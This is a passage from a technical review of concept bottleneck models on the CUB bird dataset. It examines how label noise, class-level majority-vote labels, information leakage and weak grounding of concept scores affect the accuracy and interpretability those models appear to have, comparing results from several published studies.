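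Results from correcting concepts fit this explanation. When Park and colleagues replaced all the independent CBM's concepts with clean values, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 95.7% at 20% noise and from 4.0% to 53.1% at 40%. The label predictor had learned most of what it needed even from noisy labels, and the low accuracy came mainly from the concept scores.

Noise also lowered accuracy more for some attributes than for others. For each species, Park and colleagues call an attribute susceptible if noise lowers its accuracy by more than the average, and about 23% of the attributes qualify. At 20% noise, the model gets 66.5% of these right and 99.0% of the rest. Park and colleagues suspect that the susceptible attributes are more ambiguous. A simpler possibility is that they are mostly the attributes the species has, since these would also make up about a fifth of its code. A model trained on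 many false "present" labels would tend to predict "absent" for every attribute, which is right for the attributes the species lacks and wrong for those it has.

Voting easily removes these random flips, as it does independent worker errors. At noise levels of 10% or 20%, voting on the damaged labels would restore the species codes almost perfectly and recover most of the lost accuracy. This is a strong practical reason to use voting when a model is trained independently or sequentially.

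### Errors that follow the workers' doubts

Real errors are not spread evenly. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* simulates them more realistically by setting the chance of a flip according to the worker's certainty. The chance is 10% for answers marked "definitely", 20% for "probably", and so on down the scale. The flips still apply to Koh and colleagues' 112 class-level labels, so the models are not trained on the workers' answers. The image network is ResNet34.

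| Model | No added noise | Certainty-based noise | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint CBM, usual loss | 75.3% | 73.3% | −2.0 points |
| Joint CBM, preference loss | 80.0% | 79.3% | −0.7 points |
| CEM, usual loss | 80.0% | 70.4% | −9.6 points |
| CEM, preference loss | 80.7% | 75.7% | −5.0 points |

About 55% of answers have the certainty code "definitely" and are flipped 10% of the time, while the rest are flipped 20% to 40% of the time, so the average flip rate is roughly 14% to 24%. This range includes 18%, the share of pairs on which the workers contradict the class-level labels. Random errors about as frequent as the workers' disagreements therefore lowered this joint CBM's accuracy by 2 points, while the disagreements lowered the accuracy of the joint CBM in the audit by 14.4 points.

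The two experiments used different networks and settings, and 2 points may be too low, since Park and colleagues' joint CBM lost 6 points between 10% and 20% noise alone. The comparison is less clear for the CEM, which lost 9.6 points with the usual training, almost exactly what it lost in the audit, but with a spread of more than 5 points between runs.

The preference loss in the table is an attempt to make training rely less on each label. For each concept, training samples a guess from the model's predicted probabilities and updates the model only if the guess differs from the label. On average, this multiplies the usual correction by the probability the model gives to the opposite of the labelled answer. If the model gives the labelled answer a probability of 90%, the correction shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01. If the probability is 10%, the correction shrinks only from 0.9 to 0.81. A wrong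 label can therefore still cause a large correction when the model is confident, but training no longer forces the scores all the way to 0 or 1.

The preference loss also added 4.7 points to the joint CBM when there was no added noise. Park and colleagues raised their independent CBM from 74.3% to 79.0% on clean labels with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for solutions whose loss barely changes when the weights are slightly disturbed. Methods designed for noisy labels may help here because class-level labels don't always match the individual picture. Random cropping during training can also cut the labelled part out of the picture, making even a correct label wrong, according to the preference-loss paper. But both methods may simply be better ways to train, with or without noise.

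### Wrong labels that are the same for every photograph

Park and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to label the attributes of each species, so every photograph of a species again had the same labels. The reported match between ChatGPT's labels and the dataset's was only 21.8%. This figure probably measures overlap among positive labels, since two lists of mostly zeros would match on far more entries than that. A CBM trained on ChatGPT's labels still reached 68.5% accuracy, 5.8 points less than with the dataset's labels.

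By contrast, flipping 10% of the labels separately for each photograph lowered accuracy by 16.6 points. Consistency within a species seems to matter more for task accuracy than agreement with what people saw. The lookup argument predicts this, because any table of distinct codes will do, even one that describes the birds badly. However, ChatGPT's labels may be reasonable descriptions in a different vocabulary, such as "brown" where the workers preferred "buff". Training a CBM on labels drawn at random for each species would test this, because those labels would not describe the birds. If its accuracy were still close to 74.3%, that accuracy could hardly be evidence that the model recognises attributes.

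### Inflation or noise

Each side's explanation could account for part of the drop from 72.6% to 58.2%. The workers' answers contain mistakes, and the noise experiments show that CBMs are very sensitive to mistakes, especially without joint training. A large drop would therefore be expected even if the class-level labels described the birds perfectly. Training on class-level labels gives slightly better predictions of the workers' answers, which also favours the noise explanation.

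Random mistakes of about the right frequency seem too mild to account for the whole drop in a joint CBM. The rest must come from how the workers' answers differ from the class-level codes. Some of these differences are errors that do more harm than random ones, because workers disagree most about the attributes that separate similar species. Others are real variation, such as a brown female or a hidden tail, which majority voting removes along with the errors. A model that gains accuracy because this variation is gone has an easier task than reading attributes from a photograph.

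The fair accuracy for the joint CBM in the audit probably lies between these two figures. Careful labels for each photograph would contain fewer mistakes than the workers' answers, so a CBM trained on them should score above 58.2%. The labels would still vary within a species, so it would probably score below 72.6%. On that reasoning, the class-level vote inflates this model's accuracy by between 0 and 14.4 points. To narrow that range, several workers would have to label each photograph, with a vote among their answers. This would remove mistakes and keep the differences between birds, but it can't be done with the original CUB files.

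Leaving out the vote also doesn't ensure that models rely only on the attributes. With per-image labels, the joint CBM and the CEM still do far better than the 37.5% accuracy that the workers' answers support, but the sequential CBM in the informal experiment does not. Joint training seems to supply species information that comes from neither the vote nor the named attributes.

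## Where the accuracy beyond the attributes comes from

Species information can enter a concept model through the concept scores or, in a CEM, through the vectors that the label predictor receives along with the scores. Saralajew and colleagues looked for it in both.

### Probing trained models

The linear classifiers from their rounding test, which predict the species from a frozen model's concept scores, also serve as a test for a bypass. If such a classifier, called a probe, identifies as many birds as the model does, the scores can account for the model's accuracy. If it identifies fewer, the difference is the bypass gap:

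bypass gap = task accuracy of the model − accuracy of a probe on its concept scores.

For the CEM, they also fitted a probe to the internal vectors.

| Model | Training labels | Probe on concept scores | Probe on internal vectors | Bypass gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CEM | Class-level | 69.7% | 75.0% | 7.2 points |
| CEM | Per-image | 52.2% | 68.6% | 15.3 points |
| Joint CBM | Class-level | 69.0% | | 3.6 points |
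| Joint CBM | Per-image | 57.2% | | 1.0 point |

The probe on the vectors checks the method. It comes within two points of the CEM's accuracy with class-level labels and slightly exceeds it with per-image labels, so a linear probe can recover nearly all the information the CEM uses when that information is in its input. With class-level labels, about 5 points of the 7.2-point gap therefore come from information that is in the vectors but not in the scores, and the other 2 come from the probe's shortfall. With per-image labels, the information in the vectors accounts for the whole gap.

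It makes sense that the gap doubles without the vote, because the concept loss then pulls the CEM's scores towards the workers' answers, from which the best classifier identified only 37.5% of the birds. The species loss still trains the vectors, which can store other information that helps identify the species. A joint CBM has no vectors, so the species loss has to act on its scores, which carry more species information than the CEM's (57.2% against 52.2%). After rounding, the CEM's scores give about the same accuracy as the workers' answers.

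Saralajew and colleagues also compared the final answer of the CEM trained on class-level labels with the species whose code was nearest to the rounded scores. The two agreed on only 79.5% of the test photographs. On the rest, the concepts best fit a species other than the one the CEM named. The CEM's answer was right more often than the nearest code, so the vectors help it, but the concepts can't explain the answers where the two disagree.

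### Why the two models' gaps are not comparable

Saralajew and colleagues take the joint CBM's 3.6-point gap as a sign that the model partly depends on something other than its concepts. This is hard to accept, because a CBM's label predictor has no other input. The gap has to come from a difference between the label predictor and the probe, which use the same scores. Saralajew and colleagues partly concede this. The label predictor was trained together with the image network, whereas the probe was trained afterwards, and without internal vectors they could not run the same check as for the CEM.

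Another of their results suggests how large such differences can be. For the patch model trained on class-level labels, the probe reaches 42.8% with the exact scores and 46.0% with rounded ones. Rounding can only remove information, so the probe on the exact scores must be at least three points less accurate than those scores allow. A gap of 3.6 points is therefore weak evidence. The CEM's gaps are larger, and the probe on the vectors independently supports them.

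### What lets species information into the scores

With class-level labels, the scores alone are enough for about 69% accuracy in both models, so high accuracy does not require a bypass. To find out which design choices put the information needed for this accuracy into the scores, Saralajew and colleagues built a family of models from one template, changing one part at a time.

The template computes a feature vector for each concept at every location in the picture and compares it with a learned vector for that concept. The concept score is the best match anywhere:

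s(i) = max over locations of cos(feature vector for concept i, learned vector for concept i).

The score lies between −1 and 1. In most versions, the team trained the network on the concept loss only and then fitted a linear probe to the frozen scores, which amounts to sequential training. They replaced ResNet50 with BagNet, in which each feature depends on one small patch, to limit how much of the picture each score can use. The pictures are 224 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel patch covers about 2% of the area.

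All the results below use class-level labels.

| Image network | Features | Training loss | Concept accuracy | Concept AUC | Probe accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | Separate for each concept | Concepts | 95.8% | 92.9% | 72.1% |
| ResNet50 | Shared | Concepts | 82.5% | 84.0% | 64.7% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | Separate for each concept | Concepts | 90.4% | 83.2% | 42.8% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | Shared | Concepts | 77.2% | 70.5% | 20.6% |
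| BagNet, 33 pixels | Separate for each concept | Concepts and species | 70.6% | 72.4% | 55.0% |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | Separate for each concept | Concepts | 84.0% | 80.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | Separate for each concept | Concepts | 76.2% | 74.0% | 15.9% |

Patch size has the largest effect. Probe accuracy falls from 72% with ResNet50 to 43%, 32% and 16% as the patches shrink. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in ResNet50's scores comes from visual context outside a local patch.

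Part of the drop probably occurs because attributes are harder to recognise in a small patch. Most of the 112 attributes are colours of a named body part, and a small patch of brown feathers often doesn't show whether it belongs to the nape, the back or the wing. Nor can it show the bird's size. A person judging each attribute from such a patch alone would also get many of them wrong. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for shapes, patterns and colours that span several parts, and concept accuracy does fall along with probe accuracy. So the 29-point drop from ResNet50 to the 33-pixel model reflects both fewer species cues and a reduced ability to recognise attributes, and the experiment can't separate the two.

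They also say that the 33-pixel model's scores carry about as much species information as the workers' answers, since 43% with class-level labels and 25% with per-image labels both fall in a band around the workers' 37.5%. That band is too wide for this to be strong evidence. It is fairer to compare the 37.5% with the 25%, since both come from per-image labels, and the 25% is 12.5 points lower.

When all concepts share one feature vector at each location, accuracy drops for both networks because concepts in the same patch compete. A single vector can't point towards both "black wing" and "striped wing" unless the learned vectors for those two concepts are nearly the same. The drop reflects the template more than leakage.

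**Species loss.** Adding the species loss to the 33-pixel model raises probe accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowers concept accuracy from 90% to 71%, which is worse than answering "no" to every attribute. This is the cleanest comparison in the table because the network, patches and labels stay the same. The extra 12 points of probe accuracy come from scores that match the attributes they are named after less closely.

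In an ordinary CBM, a concept score also grows with the length of the feature vector, so a strong overall response can switch on many concepts at once. In a separate study of a standard CBM, Saralajew and colleagues fixed the lengths of both the feature vector and the concept weights, and task accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. They infer that length carries species information. But their CBM had low accuracy even before this change, and the template, which ignores length, still reaches 72% with ResNet50. The drop may have more to do with how their CBM trains than with where its species information is.

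The ablation has other limits, most of which Saralajew and colleagues state. They didn't run every combination. They tested the species loss only with 33-pixel patches, so its effect on a network that uses the whole image is unknown. Replacing ResNet50 with BagNet also changes more than the patch size. And the template crops each picture around the bird, unlike the CEM and the joint CBM in the audit, so adding up the effects in the table doesn't explain those models' accuracy.

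The table shows that a network can reach 72% without the species loss if it uses the whole image and class-level labels. Similarly, in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a sequential CBM reaches 69.9% on CUB, and the proposed model reaches 73.8% under a protocol designed to rule out leakage. With only 16 of the 112 attributes, the proposed model still reaches 72.1%. By contrast, sequential training reached about 40% in the informal experiment without the vote. When no species loss reaches the concept predictor, species information probably gets into its scores mainly through class-level labels.

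### Swapping parts between models

The concept scores could encode information in a way specific to one training run. For example, a concept predictor might learn to give "grey leg" a score of 0.6 for ravens, and the label predictor trained with it would learn to associate that score with ravens. A label predictor from another run would not have learned this, so swapping label predictors between runs should reduce accuracy. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) ran this test on CUB in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*.

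They trained five joint CBMs with Inception-v3 and the 112 class-level attributes, then combined each concept predictor with the label predictors of the other four. Average accuracy fell from 70.7% to 70.2%. They repeated the test with two training methods meant to discourage private codes. The first trains a concept predictor with five label predictors at once, each of which gets a random subset of the concepts. The second also penalises reliance on unreliable concepts. Swapping the label predictors lowered accuracy by 0.84 points with the first method and 0.64 with the second.

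Accuracy depended on the concept predictor and hardly at all on the label predictor. The weakest of the five joint concept predictors scored 66% to 68% with every label predictor, while the others scored 71% to 72%.

The test can detect private codes when they exist. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also trained CBMs on artificial pictures of coloured shapes, with ten concepts and five classes. With a concept-loss weight λ of 1, swapping did not reduce accuracy. With λ = 0.01, the original pairs were still 99.6% accurate, but accuracy fell to 20.5% for the swapped pairs, about chance for five classes. The concept scores agreed with the concept labels only 52% of the time.

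They conclude that concept detection on CUB is mostly reliable. The result rules out private codes as the main source of accuracy in these models, but not a code shared across runs. Class-level labels give every run the same table of species codes to learn, so lookup models from different runs would be interchangeable and pass the swap test perfectly.

Several details fit this explanation:

- Given the true class-level labels instead of predictions, the label predictors name the right species 98% to 99.5% of the time, so they have learned the table almost completely.
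- The concept predictors get 4.3% of attributes wrong and the joint models get 29.3% of species wrong. That is about 16 wrong attributes for each misidentified bird, nearly the same ratio as for the 2020 CBMs.
- When the team shuffled which concept went to which input, the label predictors' accuracy fell to chance. They take this as evidence that the label predictors really use the individual concepts, but shuffling the positions of a species code would do the same damage.

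The most suggestive example is a photograph of a groove-billed ani that the joint model misclassified as a shiny cowbird. All five concept predictors classified the bird as black and small. For "grey leg", their probabilities were 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. For "all-purpose bill", they were 0.03, 0.42, 0.95, 0.03 and 0.93. Although legs and bills are different parts of the bird, each predictor gave similar probabilities for both attributes. The lookup account predicts this pattern if the two species' codes differ on both attributes, because a network's scores would then depend on which species it rated more likely. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez picked the photograph because the predictors disagreed about it, so it shows only that this pattern can occur.

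None of this proves that the shared code is the reason, because networks that recognised black wings and grey legs would also be interchangeable. Repeating the swaps with models trained on random species codes would help to decide. If swapping still lowered accuracy by less than a point, passing the test would not be evidence of attribute recognition. Swaps between models trained on per-image labels would also help. Rounding the scores hurt the audit's joint CBM much more with those labels, so the exact values matter more without the vote, and swapping should lower accuracy more as well.

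### Is leakage a defect?

Most researchers treat leakage as a fault to remove. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, argue that it damages interpretability and that CEMs are not interpretable because of it. They distinguish leakage about the label from leakage about other concepts. Let Ci be the label of concept i, Ĉi the model's representation of it, and Y the species. The mutual information I(A; B) is the number of bits that knowing A reveals about B. Leakage occurs when

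I(Ĉi; Y) > I(Ci; Y), or I(Ĉi; Cj) > I(Ci; Cj) for another concept j.

The representation of "black wing" contains more information about the species, or about the tail, than a correct yes-or-no answer about the wing would.

Under these definitions, a lookup model that always recognised the species on CUB would count as free of leakage, even though it never detected the attributes in the image. It would output exactly the class-level labels, so both inequalities would become equalities. A leakage score computed with class-level labels can therefore show that a model carries extra information, but a low score doesn't show that the concepts mean what their names suggest.

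Leakage measures are also hard to check on real photographs, because nobody knows the true amount of leakage. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use artificial data instead, building the label from the concepts and a leakage term whose size they control.

The main dissent comes from Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. In most real tasks the list of concepts is incomplete, so a model that uses only the concepts has to be inaccurate, and people will not use an inaccurate model. He argues that some leakage is benign. It has to meet two conditions:

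1. The representation contains the information about the label that the concepts miss.
2. The information about each concept sits in the part that a person replaces when correcting that concept, so a correction works and doesn't erase the rest.

To encourage this, he adds a term to the training loss, the species loss computed after setting all concepts to their true values.

He tested it on CUB with only 22 of the 112 attributes. A hybrid CBM, whose label predictor receives 500 unnamed numbers as well as the 22 concepts, reached 73.3% accuracy, while an independent CBM reached 47.6%. The hybrid also responded better to corrections, and its concept AUC was almost the same (93.7% against 93.9%). He then compared the five largest weights for each species in the two label predictors. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as between two independent CBMs trained with different random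 seeds. Without the extra loss term, 2.0 matched.

He mainly wants to refute the claim that leakage ruins interventions, and this is good evidence that it need not. It is weaker evidence about explanations, because the five largest weights can be on named concepts while 500 small ones together decide the answer. Something other than the 22 concepts must explain most of the 26 points that the hybrid gains. He replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage also explains only part of the task when concepts are missing. However, it is unclear how much accuracy a model must lose by using a short list of concepts, since *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* reports 72.1% with 16 well-chosen attributes.

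His experiments also use class-level labels, which probably raise both the concept AUC and the gain from corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls CUB's 112 attributes complete by construction because each species has its own concept profile, which is true of the class-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues call CUB an incomplete setting, which is true of the workers' answers. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to task labels that the concepts don't fully determine. By that account, a CEM trained on class-level labels should have nothing to leak, yet its vectors still give about 5 points more accuracy than its scores. This is probably because the model works with predicted concepts, which are often wrong, and the vectors help make up for the errors.

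The two sides disagree less about whether leakage can be harmless than their papers' titles suggest. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be benign, but want researchers to identify where the accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. The two sides disagree mainly about shortcuts, such as scoring "black tail" from the look of the whole bird. Espinosa Zarlenga considers shortcuts a legitimate worry but sets them aside as a general problem of neural networks. But they matter more in a CBM on CUB, because people inspect the named scores, and a shortcut inside a score is harder to notice than 500 extra unnamed inputs.

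Havasi and colleagues had already proposed a compromise in 2022. Their model learns extra yes/no concepts in a side channel and can predict with or without it, so a user can measure how much accuracy depends on unnamed information. With class-level labels on CUB, that measurement has the same weakness as their completeness score.

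## Whether concept scores follow the visible attribute

A "yellow wing" score describes the wing only if it depends on the part of the image that shows the wing. Researchers call this property grounding. Concept accuracy doesn't measure grounding, so researchers have traced scores back to the pixels that produced them, or changed the pixels to see whether the scores change too.

### Saliency maps and body parts

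Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained CBMs on the 112 class-level attributes and drew saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a chosen output. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. The maps for "leg colour" missed the leg with all three saliency methods they tried. This happened in both joint and independent CBMs, so the species loss can't fully explain it.

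The evidence is a few pictures, all from the training set. Margeloiu and colleagues also warn that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to CBMs, so a bad map could come from the method rather than the model.

In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) measured whether attribute scores respond to the right body part. For each attribute that belongs to a body part, they computed a saliency map with Grad-CAM++ and drew a 90-by-90-pixel box around its highest point. The attribute passes on a photograph if the box contains the body part that CUB's annotators marked. They calculated each attribute's pass rate over the photographs that have it, then averaged these rates to get the final score.

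They ran this on eight image networks, using class-level labels and pictures cropped to the bird. The table shows three of these networks and a model that Huang and colleagues designed to improve the score.

| Image network | CBM, pass rate | CBM, task accuracy | Redesigned model, pass rate | Redesigned model, task accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18 | 22.6% | 77.2% | 62.8% | 78.6% |
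| DenseNet161 | 26.2% | 80.4% | 65.4% | 82.6% |
| Swin-S | 11.7% | 81.5% | 42.4% | 83.7% |

Across all eight networks, the ordinary CBM passed 11.7% to 26.2% of the time, which is close to chance. If the pictures are 224 pixels wide, the usual size for these networks, the box covers about 16% of the picture, so a randomly placed box would contain a given part up to 16% of the time.

In one example from Huang and colleagues, a CBM gave "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4%, and the saliency map centred on the bird's underside. After they removed the head from the picture, the probability was still 82.7%.

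The redesigned model compares small regions of the picture with learned examples of bird parts. An extra loss term encourages it to match attributes of the same body part to one region and attributes of different parts to different regions. It trains on the same class-level labels, without part locations, and is at least as accurate as the CBM on every network. So class-level labels don't always lead to poor grounding, and better grounding need not reduce accuracy.

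It is less certain how much better the grounding is, because the redesigned model builds its own maps and trains them to agree, while the CBM's maps come from Grad-CAM++ after training. Huang and colleagues also concede that a position in a deep network's last layer may not correspond to the same position in the picture. To check, they blacked out the relevant part of the bird, and the redesigned model's concept accuracy fell much further with the extra loss terms than without them.

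### Hiding the part

Hiding a body part tests whether a concept score depends on that part, without relying on a saliency map. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out a disc around a part's marked position, with a radius of up to 30% of the image width, except for pixels closer to another part. They measured how much each concept score changed when they hid the concept's own part and when they hid an unrelated part. A score that follows the visible attribute should change a lot in the first case and little in the second.

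| Model on CUB | Own part hidden | Unrelated part hidden | Task accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 | 67.1% |
| Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 | 74.6% |
| CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 | 68.1% |
| ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 | 68.2% |

Concept scores run from 0 to 1. For every model, hiding an unrelated part of the bird changed a concept's score almost exactly as much as hiding the part the concept describes. The pattern was the same when the disc covering the part was filled with an average colour instead of black.

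Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs and ProbCBMs, which did better than the CBM on some of their other tests. The CUB results don't support that advice. These two models' concept scores change less than the CBM's when an unrelated part disappears, but they also change less when the part the concept describes disappears.

For tail attributes, Raman and colleagues widened the disc in steps and looked only at predictions that were at least 75% confident. Even large discs barely changed these predictions. The team concludes that the models infer the tail's colour from the head or body, and suggests that the models learn to do so because some training photographs hide the tail. Training on class-level labels rewards this inference, since the labels stay the same when the tail is out of view.

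The same test gave a clearer gap on COCO, a set of everyday scenes in which the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons. The CBM's score changed by 0.144 when the object was hidden and by 0.095 when an unrelated object was hidden. Labels in COCO vary from picture to picture, which might explain the clearer gap, though a bowl is also easier to separate from a spoon than a bird's nape is from its back.

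Raman and colleagues also prove that correlated concepts make this kind of shortcut possible. Suppose there are s clues about an attribute, each a known value of some other attribute. Each clue holds in at least a share β of the photographs, and when it holds, it gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. Then some predictor that uses only the clues has an error of at most

α + (1 − β)^s.

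If the ten clues are independent, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.3, the bound is 0.05 + 0.7^10, or about 8%, even if the model uses no visual evidence of the attribute itself. On CUB with class-level labels, the other attributes together usually identify the species, and the species determines the missing attribute.

Poor grounding also occurs without class-level attribute labels. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, tested label-free CBMs, which use large pretrained models in place of human attribute labels. They hand-marked the body parts in a sample of pictures, blacked out the box around each concept that GPT-4o judged to be present, and compared the concept's score before and after. According to Saralajew and colleagues, the scores of label-free CBMs kept 87% to 90% of their value.

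That figure may exaggerate the problem, because Jeon and colleagues first pass each score through the sigmoid function, which flattens high values. A raw score that falls from 4 to 2.5 keeps 94% of its value after the sigmoid, although the drop may change the label predictor's output a lot. Still, these models never trained on Koh and colleagues' labels, so the majority vote can't be the only cause of ungrounded scores.

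### Where the strongest patch is

Saralajew and colleagues changed the labels while keeping the model the same, which none of these tests did. They used the patch model from their ablation, in which each concept score comes from the best-matching patch of 33 by 33 pixels. The patch that produced each score is known exactly, so no saliency method is needed to find it.

They trained one version on class-level labels and one on per-image labels. For each, they checked whether the centre of the winning patch lay within about 34 pixels of the correct body part in an image 224 pixels wide. They counted only cases in which the attribute was present, the worker's certainty was at least "probably", the model predicted the attribute, and the part was visible. This left about 68,000 image-attribute pairs for the class-level version and 77,000 for the per-image version.

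| Attributes of the | Class-level labels | Per-image labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |
| All parts | 42% | 48% |

With class-level labels, the model relies on the head for nearly every attribute. In the examples that Saralajew and colleagues print, which include "yellow wing", the strongest patches are often on the head. The 80% for head attributes is therefore weak evidence of grounding, since a model that always used the head would get them right automatically. The fall to 59% with per-image labels may simply reflect the loss of that advantage.

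Saralajew and colleagues found a similar result with a stricter check. They took pairs of attributes with the same description but different parts, such as a black wing and a black belly, and tested whether the winning patch for each attribute was closer to that attribute's part than to the other. Guessing would give 50%. The class-level version got 51.9% and the per-image version 56.9%, so even the better version barely distinguished the parts.

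Class-level labels are the same in every photograph of a species, so a detector can predict any attribute by recognising the species from its head. Suppose that photographs of black-tailed species show the tail 70% of the time and the head 95% of the time (invented numbers). All of them are labelled "black tail". A detector that looks for a black tail misses 30% of these photographs, while one that recognises the heads of black-tailed species misses only 5%, so the second has a lower concept loss. The same argument applies to the belly, wings and legs. The head is also where many species differ most, so it identifies a species' labels better than a patch of brown wing would.

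Per-image labels weaken the shortcut, because they vary within a species and the head no longer predicts them all.

In some cases, a model may use the head to predict back color without relying on the species. Birds with black heads often have black backs, and a model could learn that rule across species. Its score for back color would still depend on the wrong part of the bird.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the labels, because the certainty weights in the per-image version's loss could by themselves have discouraged the model from guessing at hidden parts. Saralajew and colleagues also left out the joint CBM and the CEM, which have no patch to trace a score back to, and the test doesn't cover attributes that the model wrongly predicts as present.

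The model localizes tails and legs badly whichever labels it trains on. A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the picture, so the scores of 8% for tails and 4% for legs are no better than chance. These parts are small and often near the edge, and the patch centres are 8 pixels apart. The test therefore can't show whether better labels would tie the tail and leg attributes to those parts in a model that could detect them properly.

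### Blurring the part

Saralajew and colleagues also ran a hiding test that works on a CEM. For each attribute present in a photograph, they blurred the body part it belongs to and compared the drop in the attribute's score with the drops after blurring an unrelated part or a random area. Both models in the table were trained on class-level labels. The drops for unrelated parts and random areas are calculated by subtraction, using the differences they report.

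| Model | Own part blurred | Unrelated part blurred | Random area blurred | Species prediction changes when own part is blurred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch model | 0.437 | 0.284 | 0.082 | 29.1% |
| CEM | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 19.4% |

The CEM's scores fall only slightly when the blur covers the right part, and almost as much when it covers the wrong one. Raman and colleagues found nearly the same two drops for their CEM, 0.035 and 0.034, using black discs instead of blur. The agreement is unlikely to be a fluke, because the two teams used different masks and training set-ups.

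Yet the CEM's predicted species changed in 19.4% of the cases. Its label predictor also receives the vectors, which evidently change with the blur when the scores do not. Someone who compared the "black wing" score before and after the blur would find it almost unchanged, so the score would not explain why the prediction changed.

It is harder to tell how many of those switches come from losing the part, because Saralajew and colleagues report no rate of changed species for random or unrelated blurs, and any blur might disrupt a network trained on sharp photographs. Only the contrasts within a row are informative, because the patch model's scores run from −1 to 1 while the CEM's run from 0 to 1, and the CEM's probabilities are subject to the same flattening as the label-free scores.

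The patch model's scores respond to local evidence, but often to the wrong evidence. Masking the head caused an average drop of 0.755 and changed the species prediction 49.4% of the time, compared with 0.135 and 13.9% for masks on other parts. This agrees with the localization test and doesn't depend on where the winning patch is centred.

### Birds with one attribute changed

Hiding a part shows whether a concept score depends on that part, but not whether the score would change if the part looked different. *SUB* tests this with synthetic bird images that swap one attribute for another. A CBM should detect the new attribute and stop predicting the old one.

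Human annotators recognised the new attribute 94.0% of the time and correctly left out the old one 96.8% of the time. The best CBM-type model, a CEM, detected the new attribute 45.7% of the time, and every model scored below 50%. On ordinary CUB test photographs, the same kinds of model reach up to 96.7% concept accuracy. The comparison covers the 17 attributes in *SUB* that are also among the 112.

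The 50% line is a harsh standard. The new attribute is present in every picture, so a coin flip would be right half of the time, but a model that has learned how rare most attributes are will tend to predict "absent". A result below 50% means that the models missed most of the changes, but it does not mean that they did worse than they would have with no information about the picture.

The pattern doesn't match a pure lookup either. A model that recognised the original species and output its class-level labels would miss the new attribute and keep predicting the old one. In *SUB*, models that were good at dropping the old attribute were often poor at detecting the new one, which suggests that they predicted "absent" for both. The altered birds may not have resembled any species in the training data, or the synthetic pictures may not have resembled photographs. The human scores at least show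 that the changes were not hard to see.

*SUB* also gives an independent check on the labels. People's original answers on the CUB test photographs score 82.5% on the 112 attributes, close to the 82% agreement that Saralajew and colleagues measured.

### Accurate labels and varied combinations

Class-level labels on CUB have two faults, either of which could stop concept scores from following the visible attribute. Some labels are wrong about the photograph, and the labels always occur in the same 200 combinations. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, tested the second fault without the first by training CBMs on pictures of three playing cards. The concepts are the individual cards, and the label is the rank of the hand in three-card poker, such as a pair or a flush.

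The card dataset has three versions of 10,000 pictures each. In one, the cards are random. In another, the hand ranks are balanced, but the cards within each rank still vary. In the class-level version, each hand rank always consists of the same three cards, so there are only six hands and 11 concepts. In all three versions, every card that the labels mark as present is visible in the picture.

For each concept, Furby and colleagues measured how much of a saliency map's positive evidence on the three cards fell on the correct one. In the two versions with varied hands, this share was between 70% and 80% for most cards. For an ordinary network with no concept training, it was 30% to 40%, about what an even split over three cards would give. In the class-level version, the share was low for most concepts, although the model's concept accuracy was 99.99%, slightly higher than with varied hands.

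The two and the four of hearts appear only together, so the model cannot learn from the training data which card is which. The four of clubs appears in two hands with different neighbouring cards, and the model did learn to predict it from the card itself. Training can separate a concept from the concepts around it only if that concept appears with different ones across examples.

Raman and colleagues found something similar on CUB. They varied the share of concept combinations that the model trained on, and measured how far a concept's score could differ between two photographs with the same label for that concept. Training on more combinations reduced the difference. However, their use of Koh and colleagues' 112 attributes suggests that their labels are class-level, in which case each combination is a species. Training on fewer combinations would then also have meant training on fewer photographs,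 which could have made the scores worse by itself.

Furby and colleagues repeated the comparison on chest x-rays, with 13 concepts such as "fracture" and "lung opacity". When the labels varied from patient to patient, the saliency maps differed between concepts and often fell inside the areas that radiologists had outlined. In the class-level version, which kept only the most common combination of findings, the maps for all the concepts looked alike. The improvement from varied labels was modest. Even for the best concepts, less than 40% of the positive evidence fell inside the outlines, and for lung opacity the class-level version scored higher. Furby and colleagues attribute this to the model using one region for every concept, which gives it a high score on whichever concept belongs in that region.

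They conclude that grounding depends on accurate labels and on varied combinations of concepts. The card experiment supports the need for varied combinations well. It provides less evidence about accuracy, because all three versions had correct labels and so none tested varied hands with wrong ones. The x-ray labels are noisy and the grounding there is weaker, but x-rays differ from playing cards in many other ways that could also explain this.

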